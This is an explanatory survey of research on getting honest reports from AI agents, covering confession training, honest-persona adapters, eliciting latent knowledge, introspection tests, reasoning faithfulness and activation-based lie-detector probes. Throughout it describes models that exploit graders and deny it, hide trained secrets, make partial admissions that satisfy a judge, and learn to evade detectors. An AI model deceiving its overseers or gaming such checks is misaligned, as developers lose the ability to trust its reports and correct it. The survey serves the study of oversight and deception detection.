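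Wang and colleagues trained models to have an "honest-only" mode, marked by special tags, by showing them only honest responses in that mode. Habits still spread between this mode and ordinary use. The models sometimes lied in honest-only mode, and their ordinary answers became more honest. Attempts to make the mode more distinct, for instance by giving it an outlandish visual style, didn't clearly help. The method worked no better than general honesty training.

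In the word-count experiment, by contrast, confessions improved as the answers became more deceptive. Differences in the models, the amount of training, or the kind of dishonesty could explain the conflicting results. Wang and colleagues included models trained to maintain a particular lie, while the word-count model had only learned a trick and was never rewarded in training for denying it when asked.

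Using the same weights also has the advantage that the model, while confessing, can draw on the computation that produced its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. Barak and colleagues have not measured how much this helps, but they propose comparing a model's confessions about its own work with its confessions about another model's.

In a related comparison, Li and colleagues had the trained model answer questions about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out. The trained model detected hidden objectives almost as well but recovered fewer details, and it became less reliable when its instructions included an innocent cover story. A developer could use the trained model only for questioning and leave the agent itself unchanged, but the reports would be weaker.

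*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers and on while the model reviews its answer, so training the adapter can't change the answers.

The adapter was tested on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that others had trained to exploit invented preferences of its graders and never admit it. When asked directly, the model admitted nothing. With the adapter on, it flagged 96.6% of the exploiting responses and cleared 95.3% of the clean ones. The ordinary Llama model, which had no information about the invented preferences, flagged 46.1% of the same exploiting responses and cleared 98.3% of the clean ones, so a careful outsider could have spotted almost half of the exploiting responses. But in many of its written reviews, the model with the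 adapter on named the specific preference it had exploited, which an outsider had no way to know.

The researchers trained each version only once and reported the best of several wordings of the request, so the figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The adapter also protects in only one direction, because the honest persona still runs on the main model's weights, and dishonesty trained into them could affect its reviews. Users can manipulate the persona too. An automated attacker needed about four attempts on average to get it to pass a harmful answer.

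### Failures the agent doesn't recognise

An agent can't confess a mistake it hasn't noticed. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason offenders don't report themselves, using the example of a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is regulated. Most of the failures that OpenAI's method missed were unnoticed mistakes, which leniency can't lead an agent to confess.

Li and colleagues tested whether the training depends on what is true or on what the model believes. They chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. When they trained the model to correctly call those answers false, the training mostly failed to produce admissions of hidden objectives. Most of the effect returned when they trained it to call the answers true, as it believed. The method teaches a model to report what it believes, so the model will also report its mistaken beliefs.

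This result also suggests that if a judge penalizes a model for failing to confess errors it couldn't see, the model learns to make statements it doesn't believe. That may weaken the honesty the training was meant to produce.

It seems especially hard to get models to disclose facts they invented. The honest persona built by Dietz and colleagues recognised most kinds of misconduct that it wasn't trained on, but it was very poor at recognising made-up statistics without training on them specifically. They suggest that a model may produce such a number without representing it as false. This matters to the developer because an agent that fills a gap in its memory of a long review may be doing something similar.

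Before asking for a confession, the developer could give the agent a list of the files that never entered its context. The agent would not have to remember what it had skipped, and she could check its answer against the list. She could also read the confession's section on uncertainties, where an agent can report a mistake it only suspects.

### Admissions that satisfy the judge

An agent's admission is easier to believe when it names the fault, but this doesn't help the judge catch an agent that falsely denies one. If the judge can't find the fault without help, exposing the denial is as hard as checking the original answer.

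A more capable agent may also learn which denials survive, and deny only in those cases, while the judge's average performance still looks good.

A partial admission is harder to deal with than a flat denial. The agent might confess that it skipped a configuration file but not that it also skipped the payments module. The judge confirms the small fault, finds the report candid and has no particular reason to look further. Kaplow and Shavell's scheme keeps checking people who admit minor violations for this reason. A developer who stopped auditing every agent that confessed to something would encourage partial admissions.

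Judges may also reward too much confession. The judge used in developing the method tended to score longer confessions higher, and on some tests the trained model reported slightly more failures that hadn't happened. False admissions waste the developer's time and make the true ones easier to overlook.

A better judge would help, but recent attempts to build lie detectors have had limited success. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open-source models. On unfamiliar cases, the detectors barely did better than models that were only prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often beat them.

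Training a model against a lie detector can also backfire. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that this training makes a model less deceptive under conditions that include the detector catching a large share of lies and the model staying close to its original behaviour. Otherwise, the model may learn to evade the detector.

Judging a confession is easier than detecting a lie when the agent names a fault that someone can check, but not when the agent reports that it found nothing wrong.

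## Questions whose answers the principal cannot check

A judge can confirm a fault once an agent has pointed to it, but a developer may have nobody who can confirm the answers to some other questions, such as whether the code contains a flaw too subtle for her engineers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem of training an agent to answer such questions honestly, where "latent" means hidden from the person who asks.

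"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The model may represent that the footage is false, but trainers who see only the footage can't tell a true report from a false but reassuring one, so they can't reward the true one.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* use the example of a diamond monitored by a camera. In one case the diamond is safe, and in another a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show it still in place. The images are identical, so an agent that reports what a person would conclude from them gives the same answer in both cases, while an agent that reports what it believes gives different answers if it can tell the cases apart.

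### Two agents with the same training score

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to the developer's case. A human engineer labels code as correct or faulty, and an agent earns a point whenever its verdict matches the label. All the training code is simple enough for the engineer to judge correctly. After training, the developer asks the agent about code with a flaw that the agent can recognise but the engineer would miss.

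| Code | Engineer's verdict | Agent that says what it believes | Agent that predicts the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: sound | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Training: obvious bug | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| After training: subtle flaw | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

Both agents get a perfect score in training. More examples of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, because they disagree only where the engineer is wrong.

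### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues describe the agent's situation with a causal influence diagram, a network whose arrows show which facts influence which. The diagram also has nodes for the agent's answer and its score. A fact is observable to someone who has direct access to it and latent otherwise. The score can't depend directly on facts that are latent to the developers.

An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most likely. A football referee who believes a linesman's mistaken signal and rules accordingly is honest but not truthful. An agent is robustly capable if it does as well as its objective allows under every possible change in circumstances. A training strategy solves the problem if it produces a robustly capable agent that answers honestly, even about facts its developers can't observe.

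Honesty is well defined only if the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables and the agent can't be mistaken about what it observes directly. An agent with no concept corresponding to "flaw" would break the first assumption.

If the agent's evidence determines the answer and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. (The proof covers almost all environments in which the agent's answer affects only its score, so it does not cover an agent that edits the code it is judging.) Rewarding true answers therefore seems like a way to get honest ones, as long as the labels are correct.

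One theorem deals with labels that are predictably wrong. Suppose the engineer always passes code with a certain timing bug. An agent can then get the best possible score only by passing that code too, even if its own verdict is different. Random errors don't have this effect if the correct verdict is still the most likely label.

The main theorem assumes that the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares an objective that gives a point for a true answer with one that gives a point for matching the engineer. The same answers maximise both in training, because the engineer is always right there. An agent that tries to match the engineer everywhere therefore has a perfect training score, so a training method that might return any agent with a perfect score might return this one. This agent will give the same answer about the subtle flaw as the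 engineer would.

The theorem shows only that training may produce such an agent, not how likely this is. It depends mostly on the premise that training doesn't favour any agent over another that does equally well on the training data. Real training starts from a particular model and reaches some solutions more easily than others, so it might favour honest agents or simulators, and the theorem doesn't settle which. The developer can conclude that a perfect training record doesn't establish honesty, but can't conclude that honesty is unlikely.

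#### Why scoring rules do not solve it

A proper scoring rule needs an observed outcome, and there is none if nobody ever recognises the flaw. If the developer uses the engineer's verdict as the outcome, the agent's best report is the probability that the engineer will call the code faulty. Peer scoring works without an outcome, but two agents that both predict the engineer's verdict would also agree with each other.

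Friedl and colleagues also note that mechanism design takes an agent's preferences as given and sets incentives so that telling the truth serves those preferences in a particular situation. Here, the developer wants training to shape the agent so that it stays honest when nobody will score the answer.

They also want a single best answer, whereas a scoring rule usually asks for a probability. They cite a proof that no scoring rule elicits the most likely value in general. The main difficulty here, though, is that the principal has no known answer to score against. With a known answer to a yes-or-no question, the principal could give one point for a correct reply, and an agent that puts "yes" at 70% would expect 0.7 points for saying "yes" and 0.3 for saying "no".

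#### What a practical method could drop

Researchers could look for a practical method that usually elicits honest answers but doesn't guarantee them. To test it, they can build models whose hidden knowledge they already know, train them without using that information, and count how often the models answer honestly. A high rate would be useful evidence for the method, even though the theorem allows exceptions.

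Training could also reward agents whose answers depend on what is really happening, a strategy that received an honorable mention in the Alignment Research Center's contest. An agent that predicts the human's conclusion would lose this reward because it gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or stolen. But an agent that reported a safe diamond as stolen and a stolen one as safe would still earn it.

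Better tools would reduce the number of questions whose answers nobody can check. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method meant to get more out of existing evaluators. The method trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, tells the model how good the oversight is, and at deployment asks for the answer that would suit an ideal evaluator. Since no ideal evaluator is available during training, the model might still learn to satisfy a somewhat better evaluator instead of telling the truth.

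The theorem covers only training that depends on the agent's behaviour, so a developer could also look inside the model. Friedl and colleagues suggest using methods that do this to provide feedback in training, but they don't propose or test a specific one.

### Whether a model knows why it acted

All of this assumes that the agent has a belief to report. If the developer asks why the agent skipped a file, the agent may not know the cause, and rewarding honesty can't give it that knowledge, just as it can't help an agent report a mistake it didn't notice.

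Researchers therefore look for privileged access, meaning that a model's report depends on internal states that an outside observer can't see. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this to hunger, which you can feel without watching your own behaviour. It also recounts an experiment in which a model reported its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. When asked to write a "factual" sentence, the model generally reported a low temperature. A different model given the same prompt and text could infer the temperature just as well, so the report wasn't evidence of self-knowledge.

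Other comparisons with outside observers have had conflicting results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour seemed to use information that the behaviour alone didn't provide. In another study, a model's judgments about grammar matched its own word probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. The overview calls the evidence for privileged access "mixed".

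#### Injected thoughts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) created an internal event in a model and asked the model about it. Lindsey recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) for a word such as "bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Adding the difference to the model's activations during a later conversation pushes the model toward the concept. Lindsey told the model that this might happen and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

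A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before writing the word and then named the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. Anthropic's released models never falsely reported an injection in 100 trials without one. But when the prompt didn't mention injections and only asked whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected one.

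In another experiment, closer to the developer's question, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the word's concept into the activations from before the answer, the model said the word was intentional. Its response evidently drew on its earlier internal state, but was wrong about who had chosen the word.

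Later studies show that such a report may contain little information. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injections with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its usable responses, depending on the layer (the stage of the computation) where they injected the concept, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Under one of the stronger injections, it also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands.

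In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. When asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. They may have detected only that something was unusual. The researchers conclude that the original test doesn't prove introspection, but they don't conclude that these models are incapable of it.

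#### Present in the activations, absent from the answer

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered part of each model's computation in some runs and not others, then asked the model whether anything had changed. The models' yes-or-no answers separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer, but it stated less confidence in that answer after an alteration. Its stated confidence separated the runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

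A simple classifier that read the activations distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. It made no errors on new examples when it read the last layer before the answer. This is unsurprising because someone had changed the activations, and the model itself may not use the difference. Ferrara fine-tuned a model to report such changes, and it got all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs right, so models of this kind can learn to report them.

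Ferrara's models are much smaller than Claude Opus 4.1 or Qwen3-235B, which may explain why the results differ. Training may also teach models to deny what they detect. When *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) removed Gemma3-27B's internal direction associated with refusing requests, the model detected 63.8% of injections, up from 10.8%, while false claims rose from zero to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald similarly found that in trials where their models said "no", the odds of "yes" at middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed them.

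So a model's "no" can mean that it registered nothing, that it cannot put a signal into words, or that it has learned to deny having such states. More pressure to be honest would help mainly in the last case. None of these experiments shows that a model can explain an ordinary decision, such as skipping a file.

### Whether stated reasoning names the cause

Researchers test explanations of ordinary decisions by introducing a cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", having picked C at random from the answers the model didn't give. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 Anthropic study of reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet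 and DeepSeek-R1, found that rates of mentioning the hint were as low as 25% for some kinds of hint.

Newer work compares the reasoning with the final answer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each mentioned the hint. The first three rows come from *Lie to Me* (2026) and the last from *Why Models Know But Don't Say*.

| Model | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0 | 0.0 |
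| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| Several open-weight reasoning models | 87.5 | 28.6 |

When the hint appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model left out information it had. This isn't necessarily concealment, since a short answer omits most of the reasoning. When neither mentions the hint, the model may have been unaware of the hint's influence or may have kept quiet about it, and readers can't tell which from the text.

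The figures in the table come from keyword searches, and *Lie to Me* treats them as a guide to the size of the gap, not as precise rates. The results also depend on the grader. One method judged the reasoning faithful in 69.7% of cases and another in 82.6%, and they disagreed most over hints that appeal to the user's opinion. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on it, so a keyword search can either understate or overstate faithfulness.

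The developer therefore can't treat a cause as absent just because the agent's reasoning doesn't mention it.

### Reading the activations instead of asking

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build a lie detector, researchers record the activations while a model gives answers they know are honest or dishonest. They fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for lies and low for honest answers, then set a threshold that ordinary text rarely crosses. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or know about the probe, but the developer needs access to the model's internals, which she usually won't have if she hires another company's agent.

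The theorem's restriction to behaviour doesn't apply to a probe, but a probe also learns from labelled examples. If the lies in those examples always differ from the honest answers in some other way, the probe may learn that difference instead. Its training score can't show this mistake, just as the engineer's labels couldn't separate an honest agent from one that predicted the engineer's answers.

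*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses what would have to be true inside a model for a detector to work. Detection would be easiest if a single feature were active whenever the model deceived. According to the paper, such a feature probably doesn't exist, and simpler kinds of deception probably rely on separate mechanisms. If so, a probe trained on one kind could miss another.

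#### Probes that learn the wrong thing

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Their 8,916 responses came from three models and included a correct answer to each question from the ordinary assistant. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt.

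A model playing a flat-earther isn't obviously lying. The researchers count its statements as lies because they contradict what the same model says as an ordinary assistant and mislead any user who believes them. They left out questions the ordinary assistant got wrong, so the test covers only false statements that contradict what the model knows.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

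- The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction and the false one, "[11]", follows it.
- Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer more likely than a true one.
- The model plays a character who privately holds a false belief but hasn't been told to voice it.

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts, including answers that conflict with instructions, and it passed all three. They designed this probe knowing how the earlier ones had failed, so it could be tracking a feature they didn't test for.

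#### Probes on agents

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents that use tools. Its best probe detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained a false statement, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. False alarms also add up over a long job. At the 2% rate, if one flagged turn flags the whole run and false alarms are independent, about a third of honest 20-turn runs would be flagged.

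The false statements came from a Gemini model, but the probe used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the same transcripts. A developer could therefore use this method on an agent whose internals she can't see. Because the method relies on the transcript, it can't reveal anything that only Gemini's own activations contained.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more encouraging results for probes that read the model's own activations. It trained probes on up to 152,980 examples and tested them on nine models, including in an environment for detecting sabotage by agents. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe design flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after misconduct began than a monitor using another model, Kimi K3. Probes and monitors were closer in AUROC. On Kimi K3, two probe designs reached an AUROC of 0.98 and the other two reached 0.89 and 0.94, so how a probe combines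 activations can matter as well as its training data.

Specialised probes haven't clearly solved the problem of unfamiliar lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for particular types of deception, but in only 8 of 16 cases did a probe rank among the three best at detecting its own type. Many of the probes easily detected some types, such as forgery. The experiments that matched probes to types used one 9-billion-parameter model, and the paper leaves open whether the probes would work on agents that plan and use tools.

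### Recovering what a model was trained to withhold

A lie detector shows that an answer may be false, but not what the true answer is. To test methods for recovering the true answer, researchers need models whose secrets they already know. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trains three kinds. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never says it. The second follows an encoded instruction that it must not reveal. The third assumes a particular gender for the user, male or female, when it answers, but denies knowing the user's gender.

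The secret word is a weak test because an investigator can sometimes guess it from the hints without learning anything about the model's internals. The model that assumes the user's gender is harder to detect, since its answers usually look harmless. Similarly, the developer might see nothing unusual in a review that the agent had slanted toward an undisclosed assumption.

Researchers built these secrets in, so a method that recovers them may not work on knowledge that a model learned to withhold in ordinary training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) therefore uses Chinese models that already withhold information on politically sensitive subjects. It trained probes on statements from an existing dataset, combined with honest or deceptive instructions, and tried ten pairs of instructions and every layer to find the best setting. An investigator needs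 some questions whose answers she knows to choose a setting this way, and she cannot check whether it also works on the rest.

An investigator can sometimes tell whether a model is unwilling or unable to answer by writing the start of the answer herself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* started the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and checked whether the model could then name the concept. If it can, its earlier denial didn't come from a lack of information about the content. But this method also makes a model that knows nothing guess, so it needs control runs where there is nothing to find.

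There is no such control for the code reviewer, because nobody knows whether the code is flawed. If the reviewer reports that the code is sound and a good lie detector doesn't flag the report, the reviewer probably believes what it said, but perhaps only because it missed a flaw. To look for the flaw directly, the developer would need a probe trained on code that her engineers can judge, and that probe might learn to predict the engineers' judgments rather than actual flaws.
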